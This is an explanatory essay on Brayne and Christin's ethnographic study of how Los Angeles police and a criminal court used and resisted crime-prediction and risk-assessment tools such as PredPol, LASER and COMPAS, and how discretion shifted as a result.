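# Brayne and Christin on how police and courts receive crime-prediction algorithms

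## The study, its two field sites and the tools in use there

Police departments and criminal courts in the United States use software to estimate where crime will happen, who will commit it and which defendants will miss their court dates. A predictive algorithm here is a formal procedure that estimates such events from past records. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) studied what officers, judges and prosecutors do with these tools. The article, published online in March 2020 and in the journal *Social Problems* in August 2021, compares fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. People in both places resisted the tools, mainly by using them as little as possible and by obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion, meaning an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action, to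 places where outsiders see less of it, rather than removing it.

Sarah Brayne is an associate professor of sociology at Stanford University and Angèle Christin is an associate professor of communication there, according to the university's *Sarah Brayne* and *Angele Christin* profiles. Brayne studies how surveillance affects individual lives and the gaps between social groups. Christin had earlier compared how American and French journalists interpreted the traffic numbers for their stories.

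Prediction in criminal justice long predates the software. In *Big Data Surveillance*, a companion article on the police side of the research, Brayne (2017) traced it to 1928, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a model of parolees' chances of reoffending. Courts and prisons have used statistical methods of some sort for most of the time since. Police adopted such methods later. CompStat, a management system that ties crime statistics to the deployment and assessment of police, started in New York in 1994 and reached Los Angeles in 2002. Forecasting software followed about a decade after that.

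Much had been written about these tools by 2020, but Brayne and Christin complained that most of it focused on how companies build the algorithms and how secretive they are about the code. They also objected that it tended to treat criminal justice as a single block, as if a patrol officer, a sentencing judge and a probation officer were all in the same position. They thought its most important fault was assuming, usually without data, that officials simply follow the output.

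A well-known case shows why that assumption matters. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, in Broward County, Florida. As Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts, the reporters found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. How much a bad score harms a defendant, however, depends on what the judge does with it. If the judge never looks at the score, neither its errors nor any benefit it might have had will affect the decision. Researchers therefore have to observe judges as well as count errors in the scores.

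Brayne and Christin asked how much the adoption of predictive algorithms changes the way people work in policing and criminal courts, and whether practitioners embrace the tools or contest them.

### Two field sites

Brayne and Christin are both ethnographers, which means they spend long periods inside an organization, watching people work and talking with them about it. The method suits their questions because an official might well say in a survey that the department uses a forecast, while an observer riding in a patrol car can see whether officers go to the places it identifies.

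The police site is the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which Brayne named in her 2017 article. It is the third-largest local police agency in the country, and at the time it had 9,947 sworn officers and 2,947 civilian staff for a city of almost four million people. Brayne reported two and a half years of fieldwork there, in which she interviewed or observed 75 people and did one to five follow-up interviews with 31 of them. The 75 included officers of various ranks and civilian employees, working in patrol, investigation and crime analysis. She rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts while they answered queries from detectives. Outside the department, she interviewed staff of the county sheriff, a regional intelligence center and two companies that sold the LAPD its software. Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) dates the fieldwork for her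 later book to 2013–2018, so the figures in the 2017 article are best read as a count partway through a longer project.

The LAPD's divisions adopted the new systems at different times, and some that had no predictive software when Brayne arrived were using it by the time she left. This let her watch practice change within a division and compare divisions with and without the tools. She chose the LAPD because it was at the forefront of police data analysis. It held that position partly because, after the scandals of the 1990s, a federal consent decree in force from 2001 to 2009 required it to build a data system for monitoring its own employees. Brayne suggested that the department's practices may indicate what other agencies will do. That is possible, but a department with this history is not typical, and its officers had already been monitored for years when it began using crime forecasts.

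Two sets of courts appear in Christin's work. The joint article draws on a single midsized court. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes a project, under way since 2015, that covered four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Her interviewees for that project included judges, defense attorneys and probation officers. Her findings from the four courts are useful background on how legal professionals talk about risk scores, but they cannot replace a description of the one court in the joint article.

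Brayne and Christin compared a police department with a court. The two institutions handle the same people at different stages, and both had adopted predictive tools for much the same stated reasons, but they are organized differently. A police department has a chain of command in which superiors check on their subordinates, while judges and prosecutors have far more discretion. If the tools themselves determined how people use them, one would expect much the same pattern in both places. Brayne and Christin found that officers were under more direct pressure to use the algorithms, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. They attributed the difference to hierarchy and managerial oversight. This explanation is plausible, but a study of one department and one court cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from everything else that distinguishes Los Angeles police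 officers from the staff of a particular courthouse.

### What the police tools do

The LAPD used both main kinds of prediction. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, and person-based prediction scores or ranks individuals by their estimated risk of offending.

To predict where crimes would occur, the department began using PredPol's software in 2012. According to Brayne, its algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The code is proprietary, but it is publicly known to be based on the near-repeat model, which holds that after a crime, the immediate surroundings are at higher risk of another. A burglary would therefore raise the predicted risk for nearby houses. PredPol often compared this with earthquakes, in which the first shock is hard to foresee but aftershocks are easier to predict (La Vie des idées, 2016).

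By March 2015, the crime-prediction software had spread to ten divisions. At the start of each shift, patrol officers received printed maps of their division marked with boxes 500 feet by 500 feet. Supervisors encouraged them to spend time in the boxes when they were not answering calls or booking someone they had arrested. The officers then entered the minutes they had spent there into their car's computer. The forecast covered only where to go. Officers still decided how long to stay, whom to speak to and whether to get out of the car. The department's record of whether they followed the forecast depended, at least in part, on their own reports.

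For persons, the department had Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration, which also had a place-based half. It started in September 2011 in the Newton Division, an area with more than 40 active gangs, with federal money and a private research firm as partner. Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, an account by the program's own team, sets out the procedure. A small unit, at first two officers and one civilian analyst, read through the division's paperwork every day: crime and arrest reports, traffic citations, release forms and field interview cards. A field interview card is a form on which an officer records a contact with a person, whether or not there is an arrest. It has room for the person's name, address, appearance, vehicle and gang ties, and on the back for whoever else was there. From this material the unit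 picked out possible "chronic offenders", checked their criminal histories and gave each a score:

- 5 points for gang membership
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years

A man on probation with one old handgun arrest and three recent contacts would have 13 points. The score is a sum that anyone could do by hand, without machine learning. It ranks people but does not give a probability, so someone with 26 points is listed above someone with 13 but is not necessarily twice as likely to offend.

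The four large items can yield 20 points at most. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance account, the highest scorer had 31 points and everyone in the top ten had more than 25. The highest scorer must therefore have received at least 11 points from police contacts, and each of the others at least six. Among people who had all four large items, contacts decided the order, and the police partly control whether a contact happens.

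Accounts disagree about what counted as a contact. An officer told Brayne that people received one point for every police contact, such as a stop for jaywalking one day and another for a missing turn signal the next. LAPD personnel gave the department's civilian overseers a narrower definition, a field interview card whose narrative mentioned a gun in the underlying incident. A jaywalking stop would rarely qualify under that definition. Investigators reported it in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), and noted that none of the documents they received defined the term. Both accounts may well be accurate for different stations, since the investigators also found that divisions differed significantly in how they selected people and kept records.

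Police made a Chronic Offender Bulletin for people with high scores, listing their address, vehicles, gang affiliation and recent police contacts alongside a photograph. Officers could see the bulletins at roll call and on their car computers. The Newton unit made 124 in its first year. Each carried a warning, approved by the City Attorney's office, that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin was not grounds by itself to detain or arrest anyone. Each participating division was later supposed to keep a list of its 12 highest scorers. In 2017 the department changed two of the criteria so that each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the last two years added five points. By the 2019 review, LASER had reached 16 of the 21 divisions, but the department had suspended new entries in the offender database.

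### What the court tools do

The courthouse equivalent is the risk-assessment tool, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court. Brayne and Christin report that the court they studied used several, alongside digital case management systems. *Data & Civil Rights*, an earlier primer by Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), listed four areas in which American courts rely on such tools: pretrial release and bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice.

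A court official, rather than the judge, usually fills in the risk assessment form. According to The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*, the official commonly asks the defendant a set of questions and combines the answers with court and demographic records. For bail, the official may be a pretrial services officer, and for parole, a prison social worker. Typical inputs are criminal history, past failures to appear, age, employment, education and family circumstances, each with its own numerical weight. One exception is the Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment, which uses only records and has no questionnaire.

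These tools produce short outputs, such as the COMPAS score, which rates the likelihood of reoffending from one to ten. A judge setting bail would have that score to inform the decision, along with the charge, both lawyers' arguments and the defendant in person, but would still have to make the decision.

In the courts, the person who meets the defendant often passes a score to someone else, who makes the decision. In the LASER program, the officer who fills in the card may also be the one who later reads the bulletin. A court score concerns someone who already has a case before the court, while a bulletin can direct attention to someone nobody currently suspects of a specific crime.

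### The case for the tools

Despite these differences, Brayne and Christin heard much the same justification at both sites. Advocates said algorithms were more rational and objective than "gut feelings", and more efficient than leaving each decision to the judgment of whoever was on duty.

An LAPD supervisor gave Brayne the police version. Crime had fallen so far, he said, that a cluster which once meant ten or twelve offenses might now be three or four, and people jumped on it anyway. There was "an emotional element to it", and a human being could not sort out what was noise. Software, as he saw it, would keep him from sending cars after a coincidence. Another officer offered a more defensive reason, which was that federal rules forbid targeting people by race and the unit wanted everything to be in order from the start. A points table gives a reason for watching someone that has no race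 in it. (It does have gang membership in it, at five points, although the same officer said that the unit had not wanted to look as though it was compiling a register of gang members.)

Christin told Stanford News that courts often adopted the tools because of a growing awareness of racial bias at every step of the criminal process. Supporters believed that a reliable score would identify low-risk defendants whom judges could safely release, which would relieve overcrowded jails.

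"Objective" is used here to make two different claims. The first is that scoring is consistent, so two analysts given the same file and the same table will reach the same total, which no one could promise if they relied on gut feeling. This claim is true, and the consistency is useful. The second is that the total reflects the person's real risk rather than the habits of the people who wrote the file. Consistency doesn't establish this, because if officers stop some people more readily than others, that difference will still affect the total.

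The evidence for efficiency was also weaker than people's confidence in it. The LASER team said that data-integration software from the company Palantir had cut the time needed to produce a bulletin from about an hour to between three and five minutes, and there is no reason to doubt that. The team also made the larger claim that the program had reduced crime. They compared monthly figures from before and after the launch and found 5.4 fewer serious violent crimes a month in Newton, with no matching decline in 18 other divisions. But the program's own research partner took part in the evaluation, the data covered less than a year after the launch, and the fall in gun crime, which LASER was meant to reduce, was not statistically significant.

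Police departments may have adopted these tools without strong evidence that they worked. Brayne cites a theory from organizational sociology that institutions adopt a technology because others have it and because it makes them look modern and responsible, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Her observations at surveillance industry conferences fit this theory fairly well. Sales representatives often demonstrated their platform in another setting, usually a military one, and then asked the police whether they would like something similar. Brayne had expected the police to describe a problem and ask the vendors for a solution, but this happened less often.

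## Why officers and court professionals resisted, and how

According to Brayne and Christin, both police officers and legal professionals resented the predictive tools because they feared deskilling and managerial surveillance. Deskilling happens when a tool takes over part of a job and the worker's experience and judgment lose their value. Managerial surveillance here means that superiors monitor workers through the data the tools produce.

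### The fear of deskilling

The Los Angeles officers still knew the streets, but they complained that the department was devaluing that knowledge by giving them a map that seemed to make it unnecessary. Their complaint was more immediate than "deskilling", the term that the legal scholar Joh (2019), writing about automation in policing, uses for the loss of the skills and knowledge that a job requires. A deskilled officer who had followed forecasts for ten years might no longer patrol well without them.

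Most of the patrol officers who discussed predictive policing with Brayne said some version of what a sergeant told her on a ride-along: "I already know where the crime's at." She suggests that part of this sentiment may come from a fear of deskilling. But the remark is also a claim that the software gives officers no new information, which someone could believe without feeling threatened.

A captain told Brayne how such conversations usually went. When he showed officers the forecast, they would answer that they had worked the area for ten years and could have told him about that intersection themselves. He would reply, "why is there still crime there if you're so knowledgeable?" This is a weak argument, because knowing where crime happens is different from being able to stop it, and the forecast also gives only a location.

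Whether officers knew as much as the software can be tested. Brayne cites a randomized field trial in which PredPol's algorithm predicted crime better than crime analysts did, and patrols that used its forecasts reduced crime. However, PredPol co-founders and stockholders co-wrote the study, and no outsider had evaluated the algorithm when Brayne wrote. The trial also compared the software only with analysts, so it doesn't show how the software would compare with an officer who had patrolled the same area for ten years.

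In the courts, the skill at stake is judging an individual case. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors," Stanford News reported. Lawyers who have spent years learning to ask what a particular person did, and why, may feel that a risk score measures something else. They may also see that it puts a number on something they thought only experience could assess.

### The fear of being watched

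LAPD officers had good reason to expect their superiors to use data to monitor them. The federal consent decree had required a system that, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog, estimated which officers posed a legal risk. So the department was assessing its officers' risk before it began scoring residents under Operation LASER.

Before predictive boxes, supervisors had little to check a patrol crew's account of its time between calls against. With the boxes on a map, they could see whether the crew had logged any time in them.

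On her first ride-along, Brayne was surprised to see an officer in a department with so much technology type the car's location into his laptop by hand when they reached a crime scene. He explained that every car had an automatic locator, which could report its position every five seconds, but that the locators were off because union representatives had resisted them. Other evidence supports his explanation, since the department switched on the locators in its Central Bureau in March 2015 only after long negotiations.

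Officers objected partly because they could not be sure how other parts of the LAPD would use a record of every car's movements, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's review of *Predict and Surveil*, Brayne's 2020 book on the department. The worry was sensible, and officers knew from their own work that data could be collected for later use. A captain had told Brayne that there was an incentive to get people "in the system" so that the police could link new information to them. Brayne saw no solidarity from officers toward the people they were watching, according to the review.

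For a judge, the equivalent of the locator would be the score in the case file. If a judge releases someone whom the tool rated nine out of ten, and that person commits a serious crime, anyone with the file can point to that score. A court administrator with a digital case management system could also count how often each judge departs from the scores. But legal professionals in the court Brayne and Christin studied could ignore the tools without consequences, so they probably feared what managers might do with such records in future.

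### Foot-dragging

Foot-dragging means ignoring a tool, delaying its use or using it as little as possible. Patrol officers could easily do this because they visited the boxes on the map only between other duties and chose how long to stay. An officer who thought the map was useless could fill the shift with other work, or pass through a box and leave.

On Brayne's ride-alongs, officers' use of the forecasts was more mixed than their talk suggested. A sergeant driving her back from the station after a booking went to a forecast box in an area he did not know as high-crime. He thought it was an odd place for a forecast and wanted to see what was going on there. The forecast influenced him because it differed from what he knew, whereas he would have learned nothing from a box around a notorious intersection. Brayne concluded that the forecasts sometimes, but not always, replaced local knowledge.

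Some apparent resistance had practical causes. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an article about Brayne's book, describes an officer who worked from a paper printout of the predicted hot spots instead of opening PredPol on his dashboard laptop. He said the laptops had trouble loading even an ordinary web browser. An observer who counted only how often officers opened the software would have recorded him as a resister, even though he was using its forecast.

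Officers were more openly scornful when managers weren't present. A sergeant said of the department's data analysis center, "Looks bitching, but it's worthless." According to The Intercept, some officers mocked their captain's trust in algorithms by giving him a Ouija board. These stories are good evidence of what officers thought of the tools but weaker evidence of how they used them, since people often grumble about an instruction and then follow it.

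Nobody has a reliable figure for how much foot-dragging there was. The department tried to measure "dosage", its term for the time officers spent in the areas PredPol had marked. But it had two dashboards, and the Los Angeles inspector general's audit found that their data did not match, as Law360 Canada reported. Brayne saw officers follow some forecasts and dismiss others on her ride-alongs, but these observations can't establish how often this happened across a department of almost ten thousand officers.

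In court, foot-dragging takes less effort, because a judge or prosecutor can leave the score unread. Christin told Stanford News that many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools. Many people working in criminal justice questioned whether tools built by for-profit companies were reliable.

Researchers riding in a patrol car can see whether it goes to a predicted area, but they cannot see whether a judge has given weight to a risk score, so the evidence from courts must depend more on what people say about themselves. Judges who value their independence might play down a score's influence, or might sincerely fail to notice that a "high risk" label had affected them.

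### Data obfuscation

Data obfuscation means withholding, blurring or adjusting the data that a tool or a manager relies on. In the largest case among the police, officers worked through their union to keep the locators in their cars inactive, which withheld from managers a continuous record of where every car was.

Officers also acted on their own. According to a review on the Impact of Social Sciences Blog, some entered false information into the surveillance technology in their cars, which the review calls "poisoning" the data. Officers tore the antennae for voice-recording equipment off the department's patrol cars, in what Brayne called a "rash of antennae malfunction". A missing antenna is solid physical evidence of sabotage, but it does not show who removed it or why.

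The most dramatic acts of police resistance targeted vehicle locators and voice recorders, which do not predict crime. These acts were aimed at managers' ability to monitor officers, and an officer could commit all of them without having any opinion about PredPol. They count as resistance to predictive algorithms only if the monitoring and prediction technologies were connected in practice.

Keeping the locators off made it safer for officers to ignore the forecast boxes, whether or not the union had that in mind. A working locator would have let a supervisor check the minutes that officers reported spending in a box. At 25 miles an hour, a car crosses a 500-foot box in about 14 seconds. If the locator took a reading every five seconds, a crew that drove straight through would leave two or three readings inside the box, while a crew that stayed 20 minutes would leave about 240. With the locators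 off, the supervisor had only the crew's word.

Brayne and Christin also report data obfuscation among legal professionals. This is possible mainly when someone fills in the form. For example, a pretrial officer might interview a defendant who gets a few days of cash work in some weeks and none in others, and have to record whether the defendant has a job. Either answer is defensible. An officer who knows how the form is scored and thinks the defendant should be released can choose the answer that lowers the score, and the judge will see the total without knowing about that choice.

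The patrol officers were hiding their own movements from their superiors, whereas a court official who adjusts an answer changes a record about someone else, which may help or hurt that person.

### The newsroom comparison

The account of resistance began with a comparison of criminal courts and web journalism in Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017). She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, before starting her research in courts. Editorial managers had programs such as Chartbeat installed on every employee's computer. These programs show how many people are visiting each article, how long they stay and how often they share it.

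Managers encouraged writers to follow the numbers, but in some newsrooms writers did not use the programs, and a few avoided them on principle. "I find it kind of stressful," one told Christin. That writer avoided looking because of the stress, rather than from fear of losing a skill or fear of the boss, and a judge or police officer could feel the same.

Christin called the gap between the intended and actual effects of the algorithms "decoupling". She found that journalists and legal professionals both used foot-dragging, gaming and open critique to limit the effect of algorithms on their daily work. In their later article, Brayne and Christin name foot-dragging and data obfuscation as the main strategies. Obfuscation, like gaming, includes adjusting data to get a desired result, but it also includes withholding data altogether, as the police did with the locators.

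Similar resistance in newsrooms makes it less likely that police culture or legal training alone explains the resistance. The comparison also suggests why managers might tolerate it. Christin observed that managers and executives often stress how modern and data-driven their organization is. If a court or newsroom adopts a tool largely for that reputation, it gets much of the benefit just by having the tool, so it has less reason to make staff use it.

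### Why officers had to be more discreet

Officers and legal professionals used similar tactics under very different conditions. Officers faced greater pressure, which Brayne and Christin attribute to hierarchy and managerial oversight. A patrol officer who openly refused to visit the boxes would have been defying a superior, while a judge could disregard a score and openly admit it to a sociologist.

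Differences within the LAPD give some support to this explanation. According to Brayne, division captains had considerable freedom in the early years to decide whether to adopt the software, and the first to do so acted largely on their own initiative. The Intercept recounts that one captain called person-based prediction "a civil liberties nightmare" and told her he would never adopt it. Patrol officers who disliked a tool could mock it or quietly avoid it, but a captain could keep it out of a division. Comparing captains with patrol officers is in some ways more informative than comparing police with courts, because captains and patrol officers work for the same department in the same city.

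A captain's freedom had limits, though. After the captain who objected left, his division adopted person-based prediction. As the place-based software spread, another captain told Brayne he was starting to feel pressure to use it because he did not want to be the last to adopt it.

Hierarchy probably matters within courts too. Judges have no superior who tells them how to rule in a particular case, but a junior prosecutor works for a chief prosecutor, and a pretrial officer may have to complete a risk form for every defendant. People who can ignore a score without consequences have little reason to manipulate it, so judges would probably resist mostly by ignoring scores, while staff who cannot avoid the form would do most of the manipulation.

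### Resistance or reasoned doubt?

"Resistance" suggests that workers are defending their position against a tool. The word fits the torn-off antennae better than it fits the former prosecutor who told Christin that the output of these tools "is only as good as the input", and called the input controversial. The prosecutor was questioning evidence, which is part of a lawyer's job. A prosecutor who gives little weight to a doubtful witness is doing that job properly, and so may one who sets aside a doubtful score.

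Police officers can have the same doubts. *The uberization of policing*, a study of how police use predictive software, found that many officers knew in detail how errors and biases in the input data limit the predictions. This knowledge had made many of them sceptical, but they rarely expressed reluctance to use the tools. Officers are well placed to doubt the data because they write many of the reports it comes from.

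In Los Angeles, however, doubt about the data cannot fully explain the resistance. Some of the police Brayne met were enthusiastic about Palantir's platform, which lets them search many databases at once. "They catch bad guys during every training class," a sergeant said. Palantir draws on crime reports, arrest reports and field interview cards, so anyone who distrusted police records should have distrusted it too. One important difference is that investigators choose what to search for in Palantir, while PredPol directs experienced officers where to drive. The different reactions to the two tools fit a concern about autonomy better than a concern about data quality. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who praised Palantir may not be the ones who dismissed PredPol's predictions.

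Researchers could separate the motives more directly by looking at which forecasts officers ignore. Brayne notes that place-based algorithms work best for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft. Estimates of the share of crimes that go unreported range from less than 17 percent to over 68 percent, depending on the offense. If officers resist because they doubt the data, they should take car-theft forecasts more seriously than forecasts for crimes the police seldom hear about. If they resist because they fear the algorithms will devalue their experience, they have no reason to make that distinction and might resent an accurate forecast more than a bad one.

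To test the effect of surveillance separately, a department could give some crews the usual map without asking them to log their time in the boxes, and have observers ride with both these crews and ordinary ones. If the crews without the log visited the boxes more often, monitoring had been discouraging visits. If they visited less often, the log had been prompting visits that officers would not have made because of the forecast alone.

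The simplest change in a court would be to let prosecutors and defense lawyers see and correct the answers on the form before the judge receives the score. People who objected to the inputs should then be more willing to use the score. Some would probably still not read it, but that alone would not show that they were protecting their status. They might believe that a judge should base the decision on what this defendant has done, however accurately a tool can predict what similar people will do.

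## How discretion moves to less visible places

Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to parts of an organization that are "less visible—and therefore less accountable". On this view, people still make judgments after a tool is introduced, but the tool changes who makes them or when.

Brayne and Christin argue that a police department or court adopts a prediction tool to constrain a choice that someone distrusts, such as where an officer patrols or whom a judge releases. But people still have to choose the tool's data and formula and decide how to act on the result. These decisions are harder for the people affected to contest, because hardly anyone outside the organization can watch an analyst sort cards or a court official fill in a form, whereas members of the public can sit in on a hearing or film a traffic stop.

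### Where the choices remain

Officers decide what to record, and the points system in Operation LASER changed how much they recorded. One Los Angeles officer told Brayne that it gave officers a reason to fill in a field interview card on someone daily, when they might otherwise have waited two weeks before doing another. A search can also become a record. A detective explained that one national system shows how many times other people have looked up a name. He took a high count as a bad sign, saying that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught."

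Courts inherit many of these police decisions, since a risk form that counts prior arrests depends on officers' earlier choices about whom to arrest. Court staff add decisions of their own. For example, a clerk might record that a defendant missed a hearing but not that he was in hospital.

Officers also use discretion when they fill out forms. An officer who sees a man talking with two gang members has to decide whether to record a gang tie, which could add five points to the man's LASER score. A pretrial officer similarly has to decide whether irregular cash work counts as a job.

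People also exercise discretion when they set up these systems, before any case arises. LASER's designers decided that gang membership should count as much as a violent crime. Brayne also describes a pilot project that flagged similar homicides in different cities once the match passed a "merit score". The matching was automatic, but staff in an FBI unit chose which features to match on. For courts, someone has to set the minimum score for "high risk". If a county lowers it from eight out of ten to seven, every defendant with a seven is now labelled high risk.

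Officials from patrol officers to judges choose when to follow an algorithm's output. One captain worried that some officer would eventually take a forecast to mean that "everybody in the box is open season".

A man stopped for jaywalking knows about the stop and can dispute it. To dispute a LASER score, he would have to learn that he had one, find out which cards had raised it, and persuade someone to remove them. By then, it may be impossible to establish the original circumstances. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures*, a study of police databases, describes an officer who classified a young boy as a pickpocket because of what her screen displayed. The screen did not show what had happened on the street when a colleague made the earlier entry. Brayne also describes a deliberate form of concealment called "parallel construction", in which investigators build a second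 body of evidence to hide that a case began with surveillance they could not use in court.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Dan and Paul are both on probation and each has one prior handgun arrest, so each starts with 10 points under LASER's original rules. Neither has committed a crime in the last two years. Dan lives where officers fill in many field interview cards, and he has eight from those two years. Paul lives in a quieter area and has three.

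Suppose 18 points is enough for a bulletin. Officers now recognize Dan from roll call and stop him twice as often, while nothing changes for Paul.

| | Dan | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 5 | 5 |
| Prior handgun arrest | 5 | 5 |
| Cards in the last two years | 8 | 3 |
| **Score at the start** | **18** | **13** |
| Score one year after Dan's bulletin | 22 | 13 |
| Score two years after Dan's bulletin | 26 | 13 |

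One year after the bulletin, Dan's two-year window holds four cards from before it and eight from after it. After two years, the window holds 16 cards, all from after the bulletin. His 26 points are in the range of the ten highest scorers in the Newton Division. Someone who saw only the totals would think him far more dangerous than Paul, although the whole difference in their scores comes from police contacts.

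Officers used their discretion each time they stopped Dan and decided to fill in a card. Managers had earlier chosen to send more patrols to his neighborhood, and the designers had chosen to give a point for each contact. The bulletin then led to more stops. Brayne describes this feedback loop, in which the cards are both a cause and a consequence of a high score.

The loop is limited because cards drop out after two years. Dan's score stays at 26 unless officers stop him even more often, and it would fall if they stopped him less. The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a contact. If the department's narrower definition applied and none of Dan's or Paul's cards mentioned a gun, both men would have 10 points and Dan would get no bulletin.

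LASER's score adds up what Dan did and how closely officers watched him, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the total. A defender of LASER could be right that officers fill in more cards where there is more violence, so the contacts may be some indication of risk. Checking this would require an outcome that depends less on police stops, such as shootings in which witnesses identified the gunman.

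### Who bears the consequences

Brayne and Christin expect displacement to matter for racial and social inequality. Brayne explains why more fully in an earlier article. A score carries forward any difference in how closely the police watch people, but it looks like "just math", as one captain put it. In a 2020 Life & Letters profile, Brayne compared the algorithms to a Trojan horse that brings in bias under cover of impartial mathematics.

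The effect can spread beyond the person with the score. Dan's cards also name whoever was with him, so a cousin who walks home with him can enter the database without having done anything wrong. Automatic license plate readers photograph every car that passes, but the police put more of them in high-crime areas. People who notice this may start to avoid institutions that keep records. In earlier research, Brayne found that people who had been through the criminal justice system tended to stay away from hospitals, banks, schools and formal jobs, which would deepen any disadvantage they already had.

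Place-based forecasts rely on crime data with systematic gaps. Police are more likely to record crimes that happen in public, and people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. The software may therefore send too many patrols to some poor neighborhoods and too few to places where victims don't call the police.

Brayne also takes seriously the possibility that officers with better information might rely on race less, because people tend to fall back on stereotypes when they know little. Records of police activity can also expose a pattern that a department had dismissed as the prejudice of a few individuals. Officers described the harmful loop to Brayne themselves, which makes it easy to believe. But her fieldwork doesn't measure how far the loop widened racial gaps, which would require comparing whom officers stopped in each division before and after the tools arrived.

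### Did anyone lose discretion?

Discretion moves only if it shrinks in one place and grows in another. If it only grows, the tool has created new discretion and left the old in place.

Patrol officers in Los Angeles lost little discretion. PredPol's boxes put some pressure on where they drove between calls, but a LASER bulletin did not oblige them to do anything, and it gave them another reason to stop someone. Brayne's 2017 article describes risk scores as supplementing officers' judgment, which is a weaker claim than saying the scores displaced it. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* also found that officers' discretion remained important both in producing forecasts and in acting on them. The supervisors who deploy the cars are more likely to have lost discretion. To the extent that they relied on the forecasts, PredPol's designers were making a choice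 that supervisors used to make.

The difficulty is greater in the courts, because how a pretrial officer fills in the form makes no difference if the judge ignores the score, as judges were free to do. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes such a case in Pennsylvania, where judges did not use a sentencing tool and the state's own initial analysis found no effect on sentences. Judges elsewhere did respond to scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Where judges respond this way, whoever chooses the tool's inputs and weights gains some influence over the sentence.

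Brayne and Christin's two main findings are therefore in some tension. The better foot-dragging works, the less discretion moves, because the judge or officer goes on deciding as before. An official who obfuscates data by adjusting an answer to get a lower score does use discretion at the new point, but the adjustment only matters if someone later in the process takes the score seriously.

### Was it visible before?

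The argument also assumes that the old choice was easier to see than the new one. This is doubtful for street policing, and legal scholars doubted it long before there was any software. Joseph Goldstein, in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1960), pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge may later examine an arrest, but usually nobody examines an officer's decision to let someone go. Goldstein called these decisions "low-visibility" and argued that they largely determine who enters the criminal process. He wanted a review board to examine them.

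Officers on the street were not the only police with discretion. Sekhon (2012) argues in *Redistributive Policing* that departments have broad freedom to set policies under which they arrest some offenders and leave others alone. A chief who sent officers to one neighborhood's drug corners rather than another's was making a choice of this kind before officers reached the street, and without an algorithm.

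A points table may be easier to inspect than the officers' hunches it replaced. The Los Angeles inspector general could find the gaps and inconsistencies in LASER because there were documents and lists to compare, and hunches leave no such records. This helps auditors more than it helps Dan, because he can see the officer in front of him but not the spreadsheet.

The claim that discretion becomes less visible is more convincing for courts. Judges generally announce bail and sentencing decisions in public, with a defense lawyer present who can object and sometimes appeal. An interview in a pretrial services office is not public, and no defense lawyer is there to object or appeal. But some choices can stay visible when a court uses a risk assessment tool. In New Jersey, prosecutors can ask a judge to change the level of monitoring that a risk assessment process recommends, and when they ask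 at a hearing, the defense can respond. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* tracked these requests in a random sample of hearings in two courts, and also noted whether judges told defendants their scores.

The police case is weak evidence that discretion became less visible, since officers' choices on the street were mostly hidden already. Judges often kept their discretion, so the court case gives little support to the claim that it moved.

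### The sentencing guidelines precedent

Criminologists had a similar debate in the 1980s about sentencing guidelines. In 1980, Minnesota introduced a grid of recommended sentences based on the seriousness of the offense of conviction and the defendant's criminal history. Judges needed reasons to depart from it. Critics predicted that power would pass to prosecutors, because the charge they choose or bargain down to largely determines which row of the grid applies. They called this hydraulic displacement, meaning that restricting discretion in one place moves it to another.

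Terance Miethe tested the prediction in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices Under Determinate Sentencing* (1987). He compared Minnesota felony cases before and after the guidelines took effect. If the critics were right, prosecutors would have changed how they charged and bargained, and defendants' social characteristics might have come to matter more in those decisions. Miethe found no dramatic shift of either kind.

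This is a useful warning against assuming that displacement always happens, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' worry. Once a sentencing grid ties the sentence to the charge, the same charging decision has larger consequences, so prosecutors could gain power without changing their habits. A pretrial officer who fills in a form exactly as before could also gain power if the judge now follows the score.

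Brayne and Christin had no comparable before-and-after count. Researchers could make one in a court that keeps its completed risk-assessment forms. If officials adjust answers to keep defendants out of the high-risk group, an unusual number of total scores should fall just below the cut-off, and that cluster should move when the court moves the cut-off.

### Looking for the new location

Two Dutch studies looked directly at the people who might have gained discretion. For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build or manage data systems for the national police and observed four online meetings of their professional community. Most of the interviewees had been in their jobs for less than two years and had no experience of operational police work.

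These employees made consequential choices with few constraints. They might set the score at which a person counts as low, medium or high risk, and they decided when a system was "good enough" for a trial or for regular use. They tested accuracy, but most conceded that no benchmark existed for acceptable accuracy. One described a dashboard that had to turn green before launch. When asked how the team had chosen the standard, he said such things were what "data scientists just kinda make up". Legal and privacy experts were available, but none of the interviewees recalled asking them to check an interpretation of the rules before building it into a system.

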